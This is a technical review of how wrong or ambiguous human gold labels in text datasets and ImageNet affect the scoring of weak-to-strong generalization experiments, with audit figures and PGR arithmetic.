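# Human labeling errors in the gold labels used to score weak-to-strong experiments

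## How weak-to-strong experiments are scored and where human labels enter

A weak-to-strong experiment trains a capable AI model on answers from a less capable one, then measures how much of its ability the capable model shows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study, with the models then available, how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Measuring the capable model's performance requires an answer key. People wrote the key for most of the tasks in use, and some of their answers are wrong.

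The *gold label* of an item is the answer that the dataset treats as correct, and its *true label* is the answer that is actually correct, even if no one recorded it. An item is a *label error* when the two differ. For example, if an annotator labels a photograph of a wolf "coyote", a model that answers "wolf" is marked wrong.

### Why a weak model stands in for a person

Developers steer chat assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Burns and colleagues point out that this works only while the raters can tell good work from bad. If a future model writes a million lines of intricate code, no reviewer will be able to reliably tell whether the code is safe to run, and people would then be weak supervisors of a strong model.

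Nobody could run that experiment directly in 2023 because there was no broadly superhuman model, so Burns and colleagues replaced the human with a small language model and the superhuman system with a much larger one. The experimenters have the answer key, so they can see which of the small model's mistakes the large model copies and which it avoids. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the same substitution. This setup is also cheap, since nobody has to recruit and pay human supervisors for each run.

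A strong model can be expected to do better than copy its weak supervisor because it probably has a fair grasp of the task from pretraining, so the supervisor only has to draw that knowledge out. Burns and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the analogy between weak models and human supervisors, including that a small model's mistakes may not resemble those people would make. Human mistakes do enter these experiments, but through the datasets.

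### The procedure

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. For the text tasks, Burns and colleagues converted 22 public datasets into binary classification tasks. A multiple-choice question became several question-and-answer pairs, each labeled 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. They balanced the classes, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

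They then split each dataset's training items in half, keeping items that share a question or passage in the same half. A small model, the *weak supervisor*, is fine-tuned on the gold labels of one half and predicts answers for the other. Its probabilities (for example, 0.8 for "correct") are used to fine-tune a large model, the *student*, without the gold labels for those items. Another copy of the large model, the *ceiling*, is fine-tuned directly on gold labels as a reference for what the large model can do with ordinary supervision. All three models are tested on the same test set.

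The weak supervisor also labels the validation set, where the experimenters watch the student's accuracy to decide when to stop training. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, reports using gold labels for the supervisor's training set and the test set, and weak labels for the student's training set and the validation set.

### Performance gap recovered

The headline score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

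PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy on the test set. A PGR of 1 means the student matched the ceiling, and 0 means it did no better than its supervisor.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), the weak supervisor (GPT-2) scored 64.70% on SciQ, a set of school science questions. The student (Qwen-14B) scored 77.90%, and the ceiling was 93.40%. The student gained 13.20 of a possible 28.70 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.46. PGR is negative when the student scores below its supervisor. On the reading-comprehension set BoolQ, one training variant left the student at 62.22%, compared with the supervisor's 64.91%, for a PGR of −0.11.

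PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling accuracy, so a smaller gap makes it more sensitive to changes in student accuracy. When Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a better supervisor, the SciQ gap shrank to 9.60 points. A one-point change in student accuracy moved PGR by about 3.5 points with GPT-2 and by more than 10 with the better supervisor. If the gap is zero, PGR is undefined. EleutherAI, which scored models by how well they rank correct items above incorrect ones, set aside four datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them.

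These are all *measured* PGRs, computed from accuracy against gold labels, whereas the *true* PGR would use accuracy against true labels. The two can differ when gold labels are wrong, and errors can distort PGR more when the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the strong ceiling is narrow.

Later work still uses the 2023 results as its baseline, though they are now mostly of historical interest. On the text datasets, students almost always beat their supervisors. They recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a training term that encourages the student to keep its own confident predictions even when they differ from the supervisor's. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

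On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero for the smallest supervisors and above 40% where supervisor and student were close in size. When models predicted which of two chatbot responses people prefer, PGR was only about 10% and almost never above 20%. In a small experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the 2012 classifier AlexNet supervised two newer vision models, which reached PGRs of 58% and 42%.

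Researchers have since achieved much higher PGRs. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preference data and reached a PGR of 0.23, while a team of AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, though Anthropic found no statistically significant gain from it at production scale.

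### Who decides the right answer

"Ground truth", the usual name for the answer key in this literature, covers several quite different things.

In some of the 22 text datasets, an annotator read each item and chose its label. BoolQ pairs yes/no questions from Google searches with Wikipedia passages, and a single annotator decided the answer for most items. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain in *BoolQ* that annotators agreed well enough in a trial sample to justify spending the budget on more questions instead of more annotators. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) describes a stricter process for ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, in which several crowd workers relabeled each scenario and the team discarded scenarios with low agreement.

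CoLA's 10,657 sentences come from the linguistics literature. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, labeled each sentence with the judgment of the linguist who published it wherever they could. Warstadt and colleagues mention that even these expert labels can be wrong, because character-recognition errors in the source PDFs altered a sentence or lost the linguist's original judgment.

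Other text datasets have no separate labeling step, because the correct answer exists before the item is assembled. Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, had crowd workers choose a textbook paragraph and write a SciQ question together with its answer. Other workers added three wrong options, with a model suggesting candidates. In HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest continuation of a text, the gold answer is what came next in the original, and a language model wrote the alternatives. The answer keys in such datasets can be flawed because an option meant to be wrong may also be a good answer. To address this, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, replaced machine-written endings that crowd workers rated as realistic.

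In the chess task, the gold label is the best first move in the puzzle position and does not depend on an annotator's opinion. Burns and colleagues note that the models' pretraining data includes chess games, which record the moves people actually played. Those moves are separate from the gold labels.

Reward modeling, which trains a model to predict which responses people will prefer, is at the far end. Each item is a conversation with two candidate responses, and the gold label records which one a labeler preferred. The label can record that choice accurately even when the other response was better. OpenAI's data for this task are proprietary, so outsiders cannot recheck them. ImageNet is somewhere in between, because a photograph usually has a correct label, but the annotator may not know it.

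### Random errors, systematic errors and ambiguous items

For the score, the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and treat each label as a measurement that can miss. For annotator *i*, item *j* and occasion *t*:

Y(i, j, t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t)

Here Y is the label the annotator gives and μ is the true label. The other terms are errors caused by the difficulty of the item (β), the annotator's stable tendencies (ρ), and things that vary from one occasion to the next (σ), such as tiredness.

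In their examples, an annotator marks claims as true or false. The annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true once and false another time. Nothing about the claim explains the mistake, so it is a *random error*. The same annotator lacks medical knowledge and twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. They will probably reject other true medical claims too. An error that depends on an item's content in this way is a *systematic error*, and a model can learn to predict it.

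Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, checked ImageNet's wild animal classes with ecologists and found some in which more than 90% of the images had the wrong label. A model trained on such labels could learn the mistake as readily as it would have learned the right answer. It has less to learn from an individual annotator's quirk, unless the quirk affects a recognizable kind of item or many annotators share it.

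*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) makes much the same distinction for crowd labeling. Slips occur "completely at random" across the data and are probably easy to fix, while errors on items that people find hard depend on the items and seem harder to fix.

An *ambiguous item* has several defensible labels, or none. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". Asked whether it follows that the bird can talk, one annotator might reasonably answer yes, and another might answer that the sentence leaves it open, since grammatically the cage could be the talker. *EVADE* (2025) uses the term "human label variation" for cases where annotators assign different but plausible labels, and distinguishes these from annotation errors. Chew and colleagues, however, count ambiguity as a source of error when a task has a single correct answer.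 *EVADE*'s distinction is more useful for judging a student, because disagreeing with the gold label on an ambiguous item doesn't show whether the student is right or wrong.

In practice, annotator errors and ambiguous items appear in the same dataset. When three of the BoolQ researchers rechecked 110 items, their answers differed from the annotators' on eleven. Clark and colleagues attributed five of those differences to misread passages and called the other six ambiguous or debatable.

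### Four uses of gold labels

Researchers running weak-to-strong experiments use gold labels to train the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling model, to score those two models and the strong student, and to choose between methods.

The student does not train on gold labels, so human errors can reach its training labels only through the supervisor's predictions. A random error in the student's half of the data does not affect those predictions, and one in the supervisor's half has little effect because it gives the supervisor no pattern to apply to new items. But if the supervisor learns a systematic error, its predictions will repeat the error across the student's half, and the student may learn it too.

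In synthetic tests relevant to that last step, Burns and colleagues gave students SciQ labels with a fixed share of errors and varied only the kind of error. When they flipped labels at random, students ended up well above the accuracy of the labels they trained on. When the errors came from a supervisor that the student could imitate perfectly, students improved on it very little. The students were simple classifiers on top of a frozen model, and the errors were not human ones, so the tests show how an error pattern can pass from labels to student but don't show how often human patterns do. The large model may also have learned a common misconception from the human writing in its pretraining data, before it saw any supervisor's labels.

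The ceiling model is trained directly on gold labels, so it can learn the annotators' systematic errors. If the test labels contain the same errors, the model is marked correct for repeating them. That would raise the upper end of the gap without making the model any better at the task.

Errors in the test set affect every term of the formula, because each of the three models is marked wrong when it gives the true label on a mislabeled item. Burns and colleagues do not adjust for this. In a side experiment on easy and hard items, they assume that ground truth labels are 100% accurate.

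Gold labels are also used to choose between methods, which is their least visible use. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that they checked students against ground truth many times while developing their methods, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the text tasks. One of their results suggests how much such checking can help: stopping a student's training when its accuracy against gold labels peaked added about 10 points of PGR on the text tasks, compared with stopping by the weak labels. They call this cheating and do not count it as a method. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and concede that their test set was in effect a validation set. A method chosen this way has been fitted, to some degree, to the gold labels and their errors.

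In the same footnote, Burns and colleagues concede that tasks beyond human evaluation will have no ground truth labels. In their own experiments, they use such labels for scientific and evaluation purposes. EleutherAI point out that even if a student generalizes in the right direction, somebody has to verify it, which takes a signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

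## Wrong labels in the text datasets

Of the 22 text datasets that Burns and colleagues used, only BoolQ, HellaSwag and PAWS appear to have a published estimate of how many gold labels are wrong. Researchers have examined three others, Social IQa, PIQA and OpenBookQA, for a looser set of faults that includes confusing wording and implausible options. The remaining 16 appear to have no published audit. Estimates for HellaSwag range from 1.1% to 36%, mostly because the auditors counted different things.

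### What the auditors counted

HellaSwag gives the opening of a scene and asks which of four endings is most likely. In 2023 Surge AI, a data-labeling company, had its workers check 300 random items from the validation set for endings that seemed at least as good as the gold one, and for supposedly wrong endings that a reader could rule out without reading the scene. They found at least one of these faults in 107 items, or 36%. Surge AI called them all errors, but the second fault only makes an item too easy and doesn't make its gold label wrong. The company did not publish how many items had each fault, so 36% is best read as an upper limit on the combined share of wrong and ambiguous items.

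In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash judge all 10,042 validation items. The model chose an ending other than the gold one as the best fit in 1.1% of items and listed another ending as equally good in 8.0%. It also labeled a wrong ending as garbled or nonsensical in 85.1%, so the giveaways that Surge AI counted are evidently very common.

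The 1.1% is probably too low. Chizhov and colleagues included the gold answer in the prompt so that the audit would not depend on the model's ability to solve the items, but a model that already has the official answer can easily agree with it. They also had two people annotate 100 of the items. The two chose different best endings on 14, so at least one of them must have disagreed with the gold label on each of those. Some of these disagreements presumably reflect human carelessness, since people were expected to get only about 95% of HellaSwag right, but a true error rate of a few percent would fit this evidence at least as well as 1.1%.

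Chizhov and colleagues' estimate that 8.0% of HellaSwag items have more than one correct answer is even less certain. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge up to 1,000 items per dataset against 19 rules that educators follow when they write multiple-choice questions. By their count, the share is 18%. Human agreement was limited in both studies. When Chizhov and colleagues' two annotators listed the endings that fit as well as the best one, their lists overlapped by only 7%, and the researchers call this category largely subjective. Balepur and colleagues' best single judge model matched human verdicts on the writing rules 82% of the time, but answering "no fault" every time would have matched them 74% of the time.

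Social IQa, which asks about people's motives and reactions in short social scenes, has had the most thorough human check. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, had two researchers read all 1,954 questions in the development set under the supervision of a senior colleague. They judged 576 (29.5%) flawed. Of these, 361 had faults of meaning, such as an answer that attributes an action to the wrong person or a question so vague that several answers are equally plausible. Another 130 had unrealistic or socially odd answers, and 85 had structural faults such as duplicated questions and broken grammar.

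A duplicated question can have a correct gold label, so 29.5% is not the rate of wrong labels. Mousavi and colleagues do not report that rate, but their model scores give a rough hint. GPT-4 matched the gold label on 81% of all the questions and 90% of the clean ones, which implies about 60% on the flawed ones. The same arithmetic gives about 50% for o1, a later OpenAI model. Guessing among three options would give 33%. If most of the flawed questions had wrong gold answers, strong models should have matched them less often than GPT-4 and o1 did, unless the models had seen the answers in training. Mousavi and colleagues also describe an earlier check of 250 questions from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, a similar dataset outside the 22. It tested whether the gold answer was also the one people rated most plausible, and classed more than 22% of the questions as problematic.

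Clark and colleagues found five outright errors among 110 BoolQ items, a rate of 4.5%. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 2% to 10%. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rate, 6.2%, for PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases.

PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday task is right, and the evidence of wrong labels in it is indirect. Chizhov and colleagues replaced each gold answer with "none of the above" and retested a model. On the items it had previously got wrong, the model switched to "none of the above" 24% of the time. They take this as a sign that some of the original gold answers were poor, but a model that is unsure could behave the same way. Balepur and colleagues checked PIQA and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, for writing faults, items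 that appear online and options that give the answer away, but they do not report how many gold labels are wrong. Ten language models averaged 86% on the OpenBookQA questions with two or more writing faults and 92% on the rest, so bad writing may lower models' scores even when the gold label is right.

| Dataset | Who checked, and how | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Clark and colleagues: three of the dataset's creators relabeled items | 110 | 4.5% wrong, 5.5% ambiguous |
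| HellaSwag | Surge AI: company workers | 300 | 36% with a rival ending or a giveaway |
| HellaSwag | Chizhov and colleagues: a language model that had the gold answer | 10,042 | 1.1% wrong, 8.0% with several good endings |
| HellaSwag | Balepur and colleagues: language-model judges | up to 1,000 | 18% with several correct answers |
| PAWS | Nahum and colleagues: experts rechecked items on which language models disputed the label | 160 | 6.2% wrong |
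| Social IQa | Mousavi and colleagues: two researchers | 1,954 | 29.5% flawed, share with wrong labels unknown |
| OpenBookQA, PIQA | Balepur and colleagues: language-model judges | up to 1,000 each | Writing faults, giveaway options and items found online; share with wrong labels unknown |
| ANLI, CoLA, CosmosQA, DREAM, ETHICS (four sets), MCTACO, MultiRC, QuAIL, QuaRTz, SciQ, SST-2, Twitter Sentiment, WiC | No audit found | – | – |

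Audits may exist for the datasets marked "No audit found", particularly the less popular ones. Twitter Sentiment would be hard to audit because its real source is unclear. Burns and colleagues credit it to the paper that introduced PAWS, which is about paraphrases. They also replaced dataset names with numbers in their plots, for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot match a dataset's error rate to the PGR they measured on it.

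### Three faulty items and their causes

Nahum and colleagues list the usual reasons why annotators get labels wrong, including tiredness, inattention, inadequate guidelines and the subjectivity of the task. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes errors by annotators who do not follow the instructions from faults in instructions that do not contain enough information to settle the label. Replacing the annotator will not help with the second problem. Datasets assembled from existing text can also have wrong labels because of how their examples were put together, as happened in the first two items below, both of which Surge AI published.

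In the first, men are playing lacrosse in a large green field while people watch. The gold ending is that the men "are running side to side of the ield [sic] playing lacrosse trying to score". One of the endings labeled wrong, that they "are in a field running around playing lacrosse", is at least as good and is in better English. The human raters who were supposed to remove sensible machine-written endings missed it. The error comes from a flaw in how the dataset was generated.

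In the second, a woman is smoking and recording herself, "laying in bed by herself relaxing". In the gold ending, "there is another person in the room with her feeding her". The scene and the gold ending both come from a description of a video, which the writer had presumably watched, but nobody who sees only the text could know about the second person. The alternatives are no better, and in one the woman is "lobotomized". This is also a generation flaw, but of a different kind, because the item has no good answer.

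The third item comes from BEGIN, a dialogue dataset outside the 22 in which annotators decided whether a reply agrees with a source text. Nahum and colleagues give it as an example of a human error. The source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply is "She is the nominee in 2016." The gold label is "inconsistent", but a group of language models assigned 98% to "consistent", and two experts agreed with the models. Inattention is the most likely cause, since the answer is in the opening words of the source. Unclear guidelines could also be the cause, if the annotators thought such a vague reply should fail for other reasons.

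None of these errors comes from labelers' lack of knowledge, which is a more likely cause in datasets such as SciQ and CoLA, where the right answer can depend on school science or a linguist's trained judgment.

The way some of Social IQa's wrong options were generated may account for some of its questions with several plausible answers. *SocialIQA* (2019) explains that these options are correct answers to a different question about the same scene. This keeps them similar in style to the right answer, so a model cannot pick out the right one by its wording. But two questions about one scene can be close in meaning, so an answer to one may also fit the other.

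### Telling wrong labels from ambiguous items

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a practical way to separate wrong labels from ambiguous items. Its text datasets included IMDB and Amazon reviews but none of the 22. An algorithm picks out suspect items and proposes another label for each. Five crowd workers then say whether the gold label, the proposed label, both or neither fits the item. If fewer than three support the gold label, the item counts as an error. If a majority choose the proposed label, the gold label is wrong and can be corrected. If a majority choose "both" or "neither", or there is no majority, the item is probably ambiguous.

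None of the audits of the 22 datasets used this procedure, but some of their results can be sorted roughly the same way. In BoolQ, ambiguous items slightly outnumbered wrong ones. In HellaSwag, according to Chizhov and colleagues' figures, items with several good endings outnumber items with a wrong gold ending by about seven to one. Ambiguity therefore seems at least as common as plain error, and quoting a combined figure as an error rate may greatly overstate how many labels are wrong.

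According to *Data Annotation as Measurement*, people who manage annotation often make the same mistake and treat every item with low agreement as an annotator error, although widespread disagreement more likely means that the items are ambiguous or impossible to label. Discarding low-agreement scenarios, as the ETHICS team did, removes many ambiguous items and isolated annotator errors. It does not remove a scenario that all the workers misjudged in the same way, because they agreed on it perfectly.

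### From questions to yes/no rows

The error rates for HellaSwag and Social IQa are shares of multiple-choice questions, but weak-to-strong experiments are scored on yes/no rows made from those questions. Burns and colleagues aimed to keep equal numbers of right and wrong options for each question, so a question with one gold answer yields two rows, one with the gold option and one with another option. They do not say how they chose the other option, so the calculation below assumes they chose it at random.

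Take a question with *k* options whose gold answer is wrong and whose true answer is one of the other *k* − 1. The row with the gold option has the label 1 and should have 0, so it is always wrong. The other row is wrong only if the random draw landed on the true answer, which happens with probability 1/(*k* − 1). On average, then, 1 + 1/(*k* − 1) of the two rows are wrong. If a share *r* of all questions has this fault:

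row error rate = *r*(1 + 1/(*k* − 1))/2

With four options, this is two thirds of *r*, so if 6% of the questions have a wrong gold answer, 4% of the rows have a wrong label. With two options, as in PIQA, the row rate equals *r*. These rates depend moderately on the assumption that the wrong option was drawn at random. If the experimenters had instead kept the most tempting option marked wrong, it would often have been the true answer when the gold answer was wrong, and the row rate would approach *r* for any number of options. If the option they kept had never been the true answer, the row rate would be half of *r*.

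If the gold answer and one other option are both right, the gold row is labeled correctly, and the second row is mislabeled only if that other option was drawn. If no option is right, only the gold row is mislabeled.

| Fault, affecting a share *r* of questions | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer wrong, one other option right | *r* | 0.75*r* | 0.67*r* |
| Gold answer right, one other option also right | 0.5*r* | 0.25*r* | 0.17*r* |
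| No option right | 0.5*r* | 0.5*r* | 0.5*r* |

The conversion also turns some ambiguous items into label errors. The lacrosse item has two defensible answers as a multiple-choice question. Splitting it into rows can produce a row that pairs the scene with "are in a field running around playing lacrosse" and marks the pair incorrect. The row doesn't include the other endings for comparison, and its label is wrong if the task is to judge whether the ending fits the scene. The label is correct only if the task is to detect machine-written text. A model can learn to do that, and it would then match the gold label for a reason unrelated to common sense.

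By Chizhov and colleagues' figures, about 0.7% of HellaSwag rows are mislabeled because the gold ending is wrong, and another 1.3% because a second ending is also good, for a total of about 2%. Balepur and colleagues' 18% would raise the share from second good endings to 3%. Treating Surge AI's 36% as the share of questions with a wrong gold answer would give a row error rate of 24%, which is surely far too high.

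Social IQa's flaws are harder to convert into a share of wrong rows because they are so mixed. With three options per question, about 4.6% of the rows would be wrong if all 361 questions with faults of meaning had a right gold answer and one other right option. If all 361 had a wrong gold answer instead, the figure would be about 14%. The true figure is probably nearer 4.6%, given how often GPT-4 and o1 matched the gold labels on flawed questions, but nobody has published the count needed to confirm this.

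Two other steps in Burns and colleagues' preparation of the data change error rates. Each ANLI label records whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Burns and colleagues merged the last two labels, so confusing a contradiction with a neutral pair no longer causes an error. They also dropped random rows from the larger class whenever it made up more than 55% of a dataset, which changes the error rate if errors are more common in one class. For example, if 70% of the labels are "yes", of which 2% are wrong, and 30% are "no", of which 10% are wrong, the overall error rate is 4.4%. Dropping "yes" rows until the classes are equal raises it to 6%.

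### Near-perfect scores in EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the weak supervisor and Llama 3 8B, which has sixteen times as many parameters, as both the student and the ceiling. They used the 22 text datasets, with SciQ in two versions, and added two more. PGR was positive on 21 of these 25 datasets. Their attempts to improve on ordinary training mostly failed. In one, they removed the 10% of training rows on which a simple classifier, built on the large model's internal activations, disagreed most with the supervisor's labels. Students trained on the remaining rows did worse than those trained on all of them. A variant of Burns and colleagues' confidence term did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

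EleutherAI set aside the other four datasets, which were OpenBookQA and three of the ETHICS sets. All three models had an ROC AUC above 0.999 on them. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen row labeled 1 higher than a randomly chosen row labeled 0.

An AUC above 0.999 implies that almost none of the labels are wrong at random, though it doesn't rule out errors that a model can predict. Suppose that a share *e* of the test labels in each class is wrong at random, and that a model ranks every truly correct row above every truly incorrect one. Consider a random pair of rows, one with the gold label 1 and one with the gold label 0. Both labels are right with probability (1 − *e*)², and the model then ranks the pair as the labels require. Both are wrong with probability *e*², and the model then ranks the pair the other way round. Otherwise, with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*),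 the two rows truly belong to the same class, and the ranking matches the labels half the time. The expected AUC is therefore (1 − *e*)² + *e*(1 − *e*), or 1 − *e*. No model can predict random errors from the content of the items, so apart from luck, a score above 0.999 means that there is fewer than one such error per thousand rows.

A score of 0.999 does not rule out systematic labeling errors, because a model that has learned the annotators' mistakes will reproduce them on the test set. Agreement among the three models adds little evidence against such errors, since all three learned the task from the same annotators, either directly or through the supervisor.

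A near-perfect score can also come from a cue unrelated to the task, and there is some reason to suspect this for OpenBookQA. The ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, averaged about 87% on it. The comparison is loose, because those models chose among four options without any training on the dataset, while EleutherAI's models trained on it and ranked single rows. Even so, a model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to know elementary science almost perfectly if those ten models do not. Perhaps the correct and incorrect rows differed in some formatting detail, or test questions also appeared in the training data. EleutherAI does not explain the scores.

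Models can get many items right using such cues. When Chizhov and colleagues deleted the scene from HellaSwag items and left only the endings, models gave the same answer as before about 68% of the time, and all ten of the models they tested still got 18% of the items right. If EleutherAI's models relied on similar cues, their scores show that the gold labels were easy to predict, but the labels could still contain many systematic errors.

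## Wrong labels in ImageNet and other image datasets

Burns and colleagues scored their one image experiment on ImageNet. Researchers have rechecked ImageNet's labels far more thoroughly than those of any of the 22 text datasets. In the newest recheck, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12% of the labels they covered are wrong and that a third of the images show objects from more than one class.

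### The AlexNet experiment

The commonly used version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, more than a million training images and 50,000 validation images. The official test set's labels are not public, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set, and most rechecks of the labels cover only that set.

Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, which had learned from ImageNet's training labels, to predict labels for the validation images. The strong models were two from DINO, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels. They froze both models and trained a linear probe on each, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal features as input, using AlexNet's predictions for 40,000 of the validation images as labels. They trained the ceiling probes on gold labels and tested everything on the remaining 10,000 images.

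| Strong model | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Unlike the language models in the text experiments, DINO was not trained on human writing, so a DINO student that reproduces a habit of ImageNet's annotators most likely learned it from AlexNet.

The gap between AlexNet and the ResNet-50 ceiling is 7.1 points, or 710 test images. If the test images are typical of the validation set, about 1,200 of them have a wrong label by Volkov and colleagues' count, which is more than the entire gap. This doesn't make the PGR wrong, since all three models are scored against the same labels.

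A later paper on vision models, *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), introduced a training loss that adjusts to the weak supervision. It reports stronger results, with students that outperform strong models fine-tuned on whole datasets. Such a student has a PGR above 1, so the model trained on gold labels was not a ceiling. Errors in the training labels could be one reason, although a better training method could have the same effect.

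### How ImageNet got its labels

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) describe the labeling in detail in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. ImageNet's makers took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and entered the names of each class into several search engines. They also searched in other languages and with the parent class added, as in "whippet dog". Every image returned for "whippet" had "whippet" as its proposed label from then on.

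Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then looked at grids of these images beside a description of the class. They ticked each image that contained such an object, and an image entered the dataset if a convincing majority ticked it. The workers were not asked what each image showed, and they did not know what the other 999 classes were. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows an image labeled "passenger car" that is plainly of a school bus, which is also an ImageNet class. A worker who sees only the words "passenger car" can easily tick this image.

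Tsipras and colleagues tested how readily workers accept labels when asked this question. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and collected about 14 possible labels per image from the guesses of ten models. They then asked new workers the original yes/no question about each label. For nearly 40% of the images, workers selected another label at least as often as the gold one. Workers accepted far fewer labels when they saw the likely ones side by side and had to choose one for each object. In doubtful cases, then, the gold label effectively came from the search engine, and workers accepted it.

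Search engines tend to repeat the same mistake for a class, so many of the resulting errors are systematic. Images with several objects cause the most problems. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) describes one with a groom, a bow tie and a gown in the foreground. All three are ImageNet classes, but the gold label is "picket fence", for the fence behind them. Of Tsipras and colleagues' 10,000 images, 2,156 contained objects from at least two classes. For 650 of those, most workers chose a different main object from the gold label. The gold label is often the more distinctive object, such as a pickelhaube (a spiked German helmet) worn with a military uniform, presumably because that was the search term.

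When several labels are valid for an image, a model can learn which one ImageNet tends to use. Beyer and colleagues calculated that picking at random among the valid labels would match the gold label on about 30% of "desktop computer" images, most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two of the best models of the time matched the gold label on 71% of them.

Some ImageNet classes overlap because their names are ambiguous or nearly synonymous. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but image searches returned sunglasses, so ImageNet has two classes of sunglasses. The classes "laptop" and "notebook" also overlap. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that the class "tiger cat", meant for striped domestic cats, also contains South American wildcats and actual tigers. A vision model classified nearly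 a quarter of the class's training images as tigers, and Kisel and colleagues consider this a reliable estimate of the true share.

Animals that look alike are even harder to label correctly. Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel four classes from the weasel family. The gold label was right for 68% of the "mink" images, 44% of "weasel" and 32% of "polecat". Only one of the 50 validation images labeled "black-footed ferret" showed that species, while 80% showed domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. This agrees with Luccioni and Rolnick's finding for the same species.

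Dog labels may be an exception. ImageNet has 118 dog breeds, and few crowd workers could tell them all apart. But according to Shankar and colleagues, the dog labels are of high quality because they come from Flickr captions, which the dogs' owners often wrote. If so, a later annotator who "corrects" a dog label may well replace a right label with a wrong one. Beyer and colleagues allowed for this in their relabeling by counting the original label as an extra vote on animal images.

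The validation images also differ from the training images, because the makers collected them up to three years later. The training images labeled "canoe" mainly show canoes, but the validation images with that label all show kayaks. In the AlexNet experiment, AlexNet learned the label from the training set, while the ceiling probes learned it from validation images. Some of the ceiling's advantage could therefore come from familiarity with the validation set's labels, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

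### Scoring with several correct labels

Rechecking ImageNet is hard because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so models usually propose labels and people judge them. Researchers can then measure multi-label accuracy, which counts a model's answer as correct if it matches any label the reviewers accepted. Ordinary "top-1" accuracy requires the model's first choice to match the single gold label.

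Beyer and colleagues started with 19 models and kept six whose combined proposals covered 97% of the labels that experts had given to a trial set. When all six models agreed with the gold label, the researchers kept it without checking it, which settled about half of the validation set. Five crowd workers judged the proposed labels for each of the other 24,889 images. In total, 46,837 images had at least one accepted label, and the researchers discarded the other 3,163. The original gold label was among the accepted ones for 90.02% of the images they kept. Two of the models they tested gave an accepted label slightly more often, so by this measure their answers were more reliable than the gold labels.

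AlexNet's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 62.9% under the new labels. Nobody appears to have rescored the DINO students and ceilings from the weak-to-strong experiment in the same way.

Shankar and colleagues had three trained reviewers, rather than a crowd, spend three months judging 182,597 predictions by 72 models on about 40,000 images, half of them from the ImageNet validation set. The reviewers found more than one correct label on 18.2% of the ImageNet images. When any correct label counted, the median model's score rose 8.9 points, but the models' rankings changed little.

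To measure how well people do the task, five people, including the three reviewers, studied the classes, wrote a labeling guide and labeled 1,000 ImageNet images. Their multi-label accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%, and the best model scored 95.5%. Dogs accounted for many of the errors, and the best person reached 98.7% when they were excluded. An earlier test, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), found error rates of 5.1% and 12.0% for two trained annotators, even though they were allowed five guesses per image.

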